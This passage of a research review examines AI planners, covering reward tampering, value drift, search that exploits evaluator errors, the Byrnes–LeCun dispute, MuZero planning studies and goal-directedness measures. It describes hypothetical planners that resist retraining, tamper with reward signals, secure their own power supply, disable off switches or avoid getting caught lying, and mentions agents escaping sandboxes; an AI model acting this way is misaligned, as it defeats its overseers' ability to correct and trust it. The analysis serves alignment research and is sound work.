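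Conflict between desires is another source of divergence. One reward function can raise the scores of several concepts that motivate different actions, as when someone likes both eating candy and staying healthy. The balance between them may not last, because when the candy is unusually unappealing, the person can act on the desire for health and throw it all away. Byrnes worries that engineers could train an AI to have a careful mixture of motives, only for one to shut out the others, and that they might not be able to predict which.

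Concepts can also change while their scores stay the same. An AGI might start with the goal of doing what its programmer wants, and assume that the programmer has a single consistent set of wishes. When it later learns that people want contradictory things at different times, the goal's meaning becomes unclear. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, concludes that everything is conscious, and no longer values humans above ants.

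The last reason on his list is that an agent may interfere with its own training. People do this when they leave a phone across the room to avoid the temptation to check it, since they are arranging their future rewards to suit a present goal. An AGI that understood how rewards change its value function could do the same to protect its existing goals.

These reasons don't all apply to every planner. The warehouse robot could easily receive ambiguous rewards or guess their causes wrongly, but it can't interfere with its training, because its world model contains nothing about training. Byrnes's case for expecting large divergences is therefore strongest for the systems he was writing about, which keep learning after deployment and understand themselves. Demski doubted that such systems would need to keep learning in this way. He thought sufficiently varied training in advance might teach a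 system to pick up new ideas without further changes to its value function, which would make several of these problems less likely to appear years into its use.

### Future reward and the current objective

Wireheading shows why it matters how a planner uses its objective. Suppose the charging station, four steps down corridor D, has a control panel from which the robot could rewire its own reward function to output 1 at every step forever. A planner that tries to maximise the reward it will receive calculates a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, from the panel onwards. Discounted for the four-step drive, this plan scores 6.56, compared with 0.59 for delivering the parcel, so the planner heads for the panel.

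A planner can instead judge the predicted future by its current objective. If that objective is to get parcels to the dock, and the robot would stay by the panel after the rewiring and deliver none, the plan scores 0. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise reward will pursue it by any route. He proposed agents along these lines instead, which would evaluate predicted observations with their own utility function. Demski raised Dewey's proposal with Byrnes, who replied that his AGI belongs in this family. It would compare futures using its current value function, so it might come to want control of its reward signal, but would not necessarily do so. Byrnes compared it to people, only some of whom are hedonists.

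*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes changing the reward function, as at the control panel, from corrupting the information it receives. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no incentive to change that function, but it can still have an incentive to corrupt the information. If the robot's current objective is a beep, it can achieve that objective by holding a spare label under the scanner all day.

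Such an agent may also have a reason to resist correction. Suppose the engineers plan to retrain the robot to deliver mail. A planner that values parcels at the dock and can predict the effects of retraining will expect fewer parcels there afterwards, so it will score avoiding retraining higher. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if it would keep its present objective forever. This gives it no reason to protect or change the objective, but it also makes it misjudge its own future behaviour.

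A planner that maximises future reward is liable to tamper with its reward signal, while one that judges plans by its current objective may be a danger to anyone who wants to change that objective. Both have explicit objectives, and a diagram of a world model, a value function and a planner may not show which kind it describes.

### Turner on reward

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against assuming that a trained agent will want reward. In his account, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to that reward. This shapes the agent but doesn't necessarily make it represent reward or care about it.

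Turner illustrated the view with someone who watches an AI through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever it makes them smile. He expected the AI to have a collection of habits that different situations would trigger, such as telling a joke when a person is near. He thought two common predictions were possible but unlikely, namely that a clever enough AI will kill the person and hold down the button, or that it will paralyse their face into a smile. He was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent to care only about one of the usual quantities, such as reward or the number of happy people.

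John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that training favours compact solutions, and that one general problem-solving routine that can accept almost any goal, plus a few simple goals, takes less storage than many separate habits. Turner replied that constantly searching for the best way to serve one fixed objective would be very wasteful, and that humans, the only generally intelligent beings we know, do not work like that.

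Neither of them was mainly discussing agents with hand-written search. Another participant expected engineers to write the search by hand, as they did for MuZero, and found this less frightening because they would then know where the objective was. For such a planner, whether reward is the target depends partly on the code. The warehouse robot scores plans partly by predicted reward because someone programmed it to, whatever Turner's argument implies about networks that learn to act directly. But the robot still won't go to the control panel unless its world model predicts that rewiring produces reward, and it has no experience from which to learn this.

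Turner's argument applies more directly to the value function, because training produces it. For example, beeps shaped the value function of the robot that values "parcel at the dock", but the robot does not pursue beeps. Early learning may make such cases common. One participant in the debate imagined an agent that at first cannot represent the source of its reward, so it learns to pursue something that usually precedes the reward. If this works well and the agent is slow to replace what has worked, it may keep pursuing the substitute even after it understands where the reward comes from. A robot that learned about docks long before it learned about scanners, for instance, might continue to pursue docks.

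### Searching for mistakes in the scores

A learned value function contains errors, and a planner tends to find them. Suppose every available plan is really worth 0.5, but the value function misjudges each one by a random amount, typically about 0.1 in either direction. With four plans, the highest score will on average be about 0.60. With a million plans, which is what ten junctions with four exits provide, it will be about 0.99. The planner has chosen a plan that looks almost twice as good as it is, and it chose that plan because the value function was so wrong about it. (These figures assume independent errors with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1.)

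More computing power makes this worse if the value function doesn't improve along with the search. Real errors may also be more harmful than random noise, because they are likely to be largest for unusual plans, which resemble nothing in training. An AGI that can invent technology will have many such plans to consider.

Turner took this as a reason not to build agents that search for whatever gets the highest evaluation. He contrasted two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One comes to care about working hard, and the other about finding plans that his mental model of his mother would rate highly. Only the second child has a reason to look for plans that fool the model. Turner thought that many alignment proposals would produce agents like the second child and then try to make their evaluators impossible to fool.

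A planner closely resembles the second child, since it is built to find the plan that its value function rates highest. But whether a highly rated plan exploits an error in the value function depends on what we take the planner's goal to be. It does if the goal is what training was supposed to teach. If the goal is whatever the value function currently scores highly, there is no error and the plan is excellent. Byrnes made this point when criticizing a different design. He imagined people saying that a plan exploited "an anomalous edge-case" while the AI described the same plan as a clever solution to every problem.

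Engineers can reduce the damage by limiting the number of plans, or by having the planner prefer plans similar to ones that have worked before. Byrnes suggested to Demski that an AGI could do nothing whenever its best option had a negative expected value, so that a catastrophe would require the value function to score a catastrophic plan above zero. This would work only if a detector for catastrophic plans never missed one. In Byrnes's design the planner also chooses what to think about, so its value function could in principle give a low score to looking for loopholes. The warehouse robot can't choose what to think about, because its programmers fixed how it searches.

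### LeCun's fixed objectives

Yann LeCun thinks that building objectives into a planner makes it easier to control. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model to keep a cost low. One component of the cost, the "intrinsic cost", measures the agent's discomfort at a given moment, and the other, a trainable critic, predicts future intrinsic cost. In the terms used above, the intrinsic cost is a reward function with its sign reversed, and the critic is a value function.

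LeCun's intrinsic cost differs from Byrnes's reward function because the planner can apply it directly to the future states the world model predicts. This is close to what Demski preferred. LeCun also wanted the intrinsic cost to be hard-wired so that neither learning nor outside interference could change it, which he argued would prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He suggested it might include something like pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) called systems of this kind "objective-driven AI".

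In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objected that a fixed objective is not necessarily a good one. An AI that wants to avoid hunger, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Removing these three drives would not be enough, because wanting to design a better solar cell can have the same effect. An AI may also need curiosity to learn at all.

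He then tried to work out how to implement LeCun's social drives. Workers would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby people are happy, praising the robot or in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of these ratings, freeze it, and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes pointed out that this network might give the highest score to a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, who keep thanking the robot for the drugs.

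Both learned components can make mistakes, because the frozen network has to score scenes unlike any the workers rated, and the critic has to predict the costs of plans unlike any the robot has tried. The planner searches for plans that both rate favourably, so it will tend to find their mistakes. Byrnes gives the example of a robot that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and discovers that certain visual textures please it enormously. Freezing the network prevents it from getting worse but also preserves its mistakes.

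Byrnes acknowledged that he was guessing at details LeCun had not supplied, so his objections may not apply to a better version. He also agreed that a solution probably exists in principle, since some mechanism in the brain makes most people care about others. He complained that LeCun had covered the problem in a few sentences. Byrnes wrote that someone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species should not treat whether it would care about humans as one more detail to settle later.

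### The dispute in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that it raised a $1 billion seed round. He still argues that planning makes AI safer. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Brown University (2026) quotes him as warning that it might be dangerous to act without being able to predict the consequences.

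LeCun made the case again in Seoul in October 2026. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said that future objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act. He conceded that this will not be simple but said engineering can solve it. He has also compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets and cars, which engineers achieved through continual refinement.

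That month LeCun also dismissed concern about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain them. Better sandboxes may well have prevented those incidents, but Byrnes expects a planner with a badly specified objective to behave this way too, doing what it was asked to do and still causing harm.

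Byrnes became more pessimistic in tone, if not in substance, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He argues that the only two practical ways for an AI to do very impressive things are to imitate skilled humans or to search for actions that lead to the future it wants. He does not expect imitation to carry AI far beyond what humans already know, so he thinks superintelligence will have to rely on search. He writes that such search algorithms are "ruthless-ifiers" by default. They turn an objective like "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, and drugging the human by force may be an effective way to do that. They also turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

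The two examples go wrong for different reasons. In the first, the objective omits things people care about, and a powerful search finds a plan that sacrifices them. The second repeats the scanner problem, since people can only penalise the lies they notice. Perfect lie detection would remove the ambiguity about lying but would not help the person on drugs.

Byrnes cites as evidence the experience of people who built planners and reinforcement learning agents in the 2010s, before language models became dominant. He says they will confirm that these systems exploit any loophole in their objectives unless programmers make a special effort to prevent it. This supports his claim that search finds loopholes. It is weaker support for the claim that a superintelligent planner would seize power, because those agents mostly worked in games and simulations where there was little power to seize. Byrnes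 does not object to ruthless planners that play chess or design computer chips.

One reader replied that an agent can pursue goals without being ruthless, and gave the example of human inventors, who aren't ruthless because they also have social instincts. Byrnes agrees about people. He thinks evolution selected specifically for those instincts, and he hopes programmers will learn to do something similar for AI. But he says nobody yet knows what to write in the reward function.

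LeCun and Byrnes both expect powerful AI to plan with a world model, and both think its objective will shape its behaviour. Neither claims to have a finished objective that would make it safe. They disagree about whether engineers can find such an objective by trial and error. LeCun's comparison with jets depends on failures being visible and survivable, so that engineers can learn from each one to improve the next design. Byrnes thinks that an AGI could behave well for years before its goals changed, and that engineers might be unable to fix the fault even with a misbehaving system to study.

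LeCun's constraints are easiest to imagine when the world model contains the quantity to be constrained. If the warehouse robot's model tracks where people are, engineers can have the planner reject every plan that brings the robot within a metre of a person. That constraint doesn't depend on anything the robot learned to value, and it holds as long as the predictions are accurate. "Never mislead the dispatcher" is much harder to specify. Byrnes imagines a learned world model with ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand nodes. Somebody would have to work out which lists amount to misleading the dispatcher, while the model kept changing several times a second.

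## How much of a planner's behaviour comes from planning

LeCun's safety constraints work by removing plans from a search, so they can only work in a system that searches through plans before it acts. Premise 2 of the by-design argument, that a planner picks its actions by predicting and scoring their results, also depends on such a search. The warehouse robot picks its actions this way because its programmers gave it no other way to choose. Larger systems often contain a network that has learned to act without looking ahead, and some of these systems plan only during training. One network with no planner in its design has also learned to plan.

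### How habit steers MuZero's search

MuZero, which Byrnes gave as an example of the kind of system AGI might grow out of, combines tree search with three learned functions. The first turns what the agent observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second uses a hidden state and an action to predict the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state, estimates its value and outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability. The first two make up the world model. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, such a model doesn't have to reproduce the screen or the board, as long as planning in it is equivalent to planning in the real environment.

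The search runs a fixed number of simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current state and follows promising moves until it reaches one that no earlier simulation has tried. The learned functions predict the reward and value there, and the search uses these to update its estimates for all the moves that led to that point. At each step, the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest

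Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value that the search has found after move *a*, π(a) is the probability that the policy gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. The number c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term steers the search towards moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. The more often the search tries a move, the more likely MuZero is to play it.

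This policy can keep a good plan out of the search. Suppose the warehouse robot worked like MuZero, and that after long training its policy gave corridor C a probability of 97% and the other three corridors 1% each. Somebody then moves the parcel to the end of corridor A, and the world model and value function both register the change. Driving to the end of corridor C is now worth only 0.25, because the robot would have to come all the way back. If an untried move counts as having a value of 0, then after 50 simulations corridor A scores 1.25 × 0.01 × √50, or 0.09. That is less than the score for corridor C, so the search has not tried corridor A and the robot drives down C as usual. It would take more than 500 simulations for the search to try corridor A even once. (The real program rescales values and has other refinements that this example leaves out.)

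The search also shapes the policy, because training adjusts the policy towards proposing each move as often as the search tried it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a loop in which search improves the training targets and training improves later searches. After enough training, the policy might therefore choose well without any search.

### Switching off the search

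Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much search contributes to MuZero's performance. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the control of simulated bodies. The versions differed in what they used the full search for. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the complete MuZero gets 100%.

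| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, with one step of lookahead in training | 46.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training, but not afterwards | 90.3% |
| In training and afterwards | 100% |

An agent that planned throughout training kept about 90% of its score when it stopped planning afterwards. Search after training helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Deep search was often unnecessary even during training. Agents that searched only two moves ahead still learned to play Sokoban and Go reasonably well.

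These percentages measure the agents' scores, not what caused each move. The complete MuZero searches before every move, so premise 2 is literally true of it. But in most of these tasks, the policy alone would have done nearly as well, and an onlooker could easily have mistaken one for the other.

Hamrick and colleagues used a simplified version of Pac-Man to test the expectation that planning matters more when circumstances change. They placed agents in mazes unlike those the agents had trained on. Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but beyond that scores dropped sharply as prediction errors accumulated. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator of the game helped somewhat more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

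When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that tried every move in turn instead of following the policy, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. They suggest that the value function is less accurate for moves the policy rarely makes, so a search that considers those moves is more likely to choose one whose value it has overestimated.

### Judging unfamiliar plans

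The learned model has a similar weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. From many states, they took every possible sequence of four or eight actions and compared the model's predicted reward with the actual reward. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

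In the first two tasks, an agent's model from early in training also made large errors when evaluating policies the agent learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't pick out a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

He and colleagues then removed both the value function and the policy's guidance from the search to isolate the model's contribution. With the learned model, this unguided search worked to some extent on the pole-balancing task but failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, the search did better than the policy alone on the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. They concluded that the policy speeds up the search and also keeps it among plans that the model can evaluate accurately.

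One of their results seems more favourable to planning than the earlier ones. Throughout training, their complete MuZero agents did substantially better with search than with the policy alone. They suggest that Hamrick and colleagues may have found little benefit from search because the policies in that study were already close to the best possible. They also point out that some of the benefit in their own experiments may come from the value function rather than the world model.

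MuZero's unusual training does not seem to explain the overall pattern. Hamrick and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with a model that was also trained to reconstruct what the agent saw, and got much the same results. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that similar changes had no clear effect on playing strength in Go or Breakout.

These findings bear on the coffee-fetching robot, which is dangerous because it might think of a plan it has never tried, such as disabling its off switch. The MuZero agents in these studies were worst at judging untried plans. But they were small and each learned a single task, so the result may not apply to systems with much better world models.

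### Robots that search before every movement

Some recent robots plan without a learned policy. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner for a robot arm. Its world model learned from about 62 hours of robot-arm video without rewards. Before every movement, the planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to a picture of the desired end state, much as the planner in *LaLa-World* does. On every task in two laboratories absent from the training data, the planner matched or outperformed Octo, a model trained to imitate human demonstrations.

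| Task | Planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Premise 2 is clearly true of this planner, but the planner did not look far ahead. In a comparison with another world model, it considered only one action at a time, which could move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres. The experimenters divided the task of picking up an object and putting it somewhere else into stages by supplying three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner switched to the second picture after four steps and to the third after another ten. Its search chose the individual movements within each stage.

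According to *V-JEPA 2*, longer plans are hard because prediction errors accumulate from step to step and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. One attempt to deal with long plans, *H-JEPA* (2026), stacks several world models that work over increasingly long stretches of time.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate pictures. Their planner gets only a picture of the end state and searches for a sequence of actions that leads there, with longer sequences for harder tasks. They trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, larger models were better at grasping, lifting and moving objects.

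Some of the tasks require a robot to do things that don't immediately bring the scene closer to the picture. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve such tasks when they involved handling objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. All the models used the same search method, so an observer who knew only that a robot had this kind of planner could not have told whether it could plan that far ahead.

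Searching before every movement is also slow. The earlier planner needed 16 seconds to choose each action, and a version that used a video generator as its world model needed four minutes. *V-JEPA 2* proposes, as one remedy, training a policy inside the world model and starting each search from the policy's output. This would make the robot faster, but its behaviour would then depend partly on the trained policy, as MuZero's does.

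### Planning only in training

Dreamer 4 also has a world model, but doesn't use it to search when it acts. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it interact with the game. It first learned to predict what would happen next and to imitate the recorded players. It then improved its policy by practising on episodes generated by the world model, a method called background planning in earlier sections. When it plays the real game, the policy directly outputs mouse and keyboard actions.

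In 1,000 hour-long test games, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It found a diamond in 0.7%, which no earlier agent trained only on recordings had done. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 actions, to find one.

The agent's own objective gave little weight to rewards that far in the future. Its discount factor was 0.997, so a reward 1,000 actions away counted for about 5% as much as an immediate one. Hafner and colleagues supplied the longer plan, as people had for the robot arm, by giving the agent a fixed series of smaller tasks that led up to the diamond.

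Dreamer 4 uses its reward model and value function only during training, so changing them afterwards would not change how it plays. Changing the picture given to the robot arm, however, would change its next movement at once. Premise 2 is therefore true of the robot arm but false of Dreamer 4 while it plays, even though a diagram of Dreamer 4, with its world model, reward model, value function and policy, might look much like a diagram of a planner.

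Other new systems are harder to classify from a list of their parts. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a predictor of the future together with an "action expert". Such a system has learned to predict, but one would still have to check how it uses its predictions when it acts.

### A network that learned to plan

An agent built without a planner can also behave as if it plans. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues built a model-free agent for such games, using a network that passes information through the same layers several times before each move. It had no separate world model or search procedure, but it played Sokoban better when given extra time before moving. Later work found that such agents outperform MuZero at the game.

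This could mean that the network plans, or that it has learned very good rules of thumb. To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network's internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers first used probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the maze, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the maze, so the network had already computed much of this information.

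The predictions, drawn as arrows on the maze, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network appeared to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. It sometimes replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

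The routes might still have predicted the agent's behaviour without helping to cause it. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed mazes with a short route and a long route to the same result, and altered the network's activity to make it represent the long route instead of the short one. They counted a trial as a success if the agent then solved the maze by the long route.

| Alteration | Success rate, depending on the layer | Success rate with random alterations |
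|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that the network's plans influence its moves. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from individual examples in which the agent seemed to reject a bad route. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in another kind of network that plays Sokoban. They say it remains unclear whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

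Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on model-free agents being unable to plan. But the result supports Ngo's prediction that an AI trained without a world model may end up planning with an implicit one. The agent's goal is also harder to find than the warehouse robot's, because no engineer wrote a search that compares plans by a separate score.

### The world-model theorem

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, suggests that implicit world models should be common. It applies to agents that are given a goal and act on it. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in a fixed order, or offer a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that on every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1,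 for instance, the agent's chance is at least 90% of the best possible.

They also assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state of the environment completely and doesn't choose at random. Under these assumptions, someone who knows only which action the agent would take for each goal can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error of this estimate is at most

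√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. It becomes more accurate as the agent gets better or can handle longer goals.

An observer can extract the model by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose she wants to know how often the warehouse robot's gripper picks up a parcel, and the true rate is 70%. She gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can flash a green light and then succeed in at most r of 100 attempts, or flash a red light and then succeed in more than r. If r is 20, red is the better bet, and if r is 90, green is. As she raises r, a robot that always chooses the better bet switches from red to green when r reaches 70, which reveals the success rate. She can repeat this for every action and result to get a complete model of the warehouse.

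Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment. They also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results doesn't need a world model at all.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's "world model" exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The model is information that an observer can work out from the agent's choices, and it need not be a part of the agent that predicts anything. A table listing the right action for every goal and every situation would contain the same information without planning.

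Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see everything, provided δ is less than one half. Cifuentes noticed that an agent with unlimited time can achieve the goals in the proof by working out which bet is better, making the right first move and then moving at random. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold for agents that also have to be quick. The warehouse robot is such an agent, because it discounts rewards that take longer to reach.

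### Testing the process instead of the label

"Planner" therefore accurately describes how the robot arm chooses its movements, but only partly describes how MuZero chooses its moves. Dreamer 4 plans in training and then acts on what it has learned. The Sokoban network plans, although nothing in its design indicates this. Someone who knew only whether each system had a separate world model would misjudge those last two systems.

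An engineer with access to a system can do better by testing it. She can switch off the search and see whether the system behaves differently, especially in situations that are new to it. She can also change the objective after training, as in the experiment that made the parcel worthless, and see whether the system's next action changes. A system may pass both tests in some situations and fail them in others, so its behaviour will often depend only partly on planning.

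Byrnes's AGI would need the same tests. The "planner / actor" in his design is learned, and could learn to repeat what has worked as well as to search for something new. Byrnes has good reason to expect a lot of search, since a system that invents technology can't rely only on plans it has used before. But his architecture doesn't determine how much of the system's everyday behaviour would come from search.

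## Measuring the goal-directedness of a planner

Several researchers have tried to quantify how goal-directed a system is. They mostly had in mind systems with unknown goals, but a planner is a useful test of their measures because its objective is written in its code. If planners are goal-directed by design, a good measure should presumably give them high scores.

### Predicting choices from a goal

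In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system scores high for a goal if an observer can predict its choices much better by assuming that it pursues that goal than by guessing at random.

The observer starts with a utility function that the system might be pursuing. Since a system can pursue a goal well or badly, she considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, she takes the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that she assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) When the system makes a single choice, these policies all have the form

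p(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is the expected utility of that option, and the sum covers all the options. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it concentrates on the best option. With k options, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln p(a) − ln(1/k)]

where E is the average over the choices that the system actually makes. The first term measures how well the policy predicts a choice, and the second how well random guessing does. In a task with many decisions, the differences add up, and U(a) also takes later decisions into account.

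In one of their examples, a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time scores 0.19 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, as does any system measured against a goal it cannot affect.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one, provided the observer considers all utility functions over each. An agent that is goal-directed about next week must therefore also be goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps an observer who can't watch for long, but it means that a high score for a near outcome doesn't show whether the system wants that outcome for its own sake or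 as a means to a later one.

### Scoring the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot takes corridor C, the right one, with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. Let U be 1 for the corridor with the parcel and 0 for the others. The best predictor is a policy with the same probabilities, which requires exp(β) = 7, and the score is

MEG = 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.1 + ln 4 ≈ 0.45

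The highest possible MEG at this junction is ln 4, or about 1.39, which a robot reaches by always taking corridor C. MEG depends slightly on how the observer writes down the goal. If she uses the planner's own scores for the four corridors (0.31, 0.39, 0.59 and 0.25), it falls from 0.45 to 0.42, because a robot that pursued those scores imperfectly would visit the loading bay more often than the charging station, whereas this one visits them equally often.

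The robot whose world model swaps corridors A and C always drives to the dead end in A and never gets the parcel. It still scores 0.29 against the true layout, because β can be negative, which gives a policy that prefers low utility. The most extreme such policy chooses evenly among the three wrong corridors, so it gives corridor A probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 under random guessing, and ln(4/3) is 0.29. If A were the only corridor without a parcel, the robot would score the full 1.39, even though it would still never get a parcel.

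MacDermott and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and consistent failure can be as hard to explain by chance as consistent success. They say in a footnote that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance, which would give this robot −0.29.

The observer can also score the robot against its own map. On that map, corridor A leads to the parcel, so the robot makes the single best choice every time and scores 1.39.

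| Robot | What the observer measures it against | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with an accurate map | One parcel, in corridor C | 1.39 |
| Takes C with probability 0.7 | One parcel, in corridor C | 0.45 |
| Planner with A and C swapped on its map | The true layout | 0.29 |
| The same planner | Its own map | 1.39 |
| Planner whose world model outputs noise | The true layout | 0 |
| Planner that always takes C | Parcels in A, B and C | 0.29 |
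| Robot with a table of rules | One parcel, always in C | 1.39 |
| The same robot | One parcel, equally often in each corridor | 0 |

All the planners in the table could run the same search with the same objective, yet their scores range from 0 to the maximum. A planner's score depends on how accurate its map is and how hard its goal is to reach by luck, and its design determines neither. The robot with a table of rules can match the best planner's score as long as nobody moves the parcel. If MEG measures what people mean by goal-directedness, being built as a planner is not enough to make an agent goal-directed.

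If every planner is scored against its own map, as a defender of the by-design argument could insist, a planner that always picks the plan with the highest predicted score will get a very high goal-directedness score, provided one plan is clearly the best. This is true of any map, even one that consists of noise. The goal-directedness score helps an observer predict where the robot will go only if she also knows the map.

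An engineer can print the warehouse robot's map, but a neural network's map has to be decoded. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to do this for a language model that moved through a grid. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the rough map that researchers found in its internal activity. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived theoretical limits on how well an observer without access to an agent's internal activity can use past behaviour to predict what the agent will do in new situations, when the agent is guided by a world model.

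### A windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes it an extra square up. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 everywhere else.

They first tested policies that were optimal except for some random moves. With 10% random moves, the score for the true reward was 2.4, and with 50% it was 0.2. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy. With 10% random moves, the function it found scored 26.1, far more than the true reward. The true reward probably scored low because random moves near a cliff reduce the agent's total reward so much that MEG models the agent as incompetent and overestimates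 how random its other moves are.

The second experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier by adding goal squares.

| Goal squares in each direction from the corner | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

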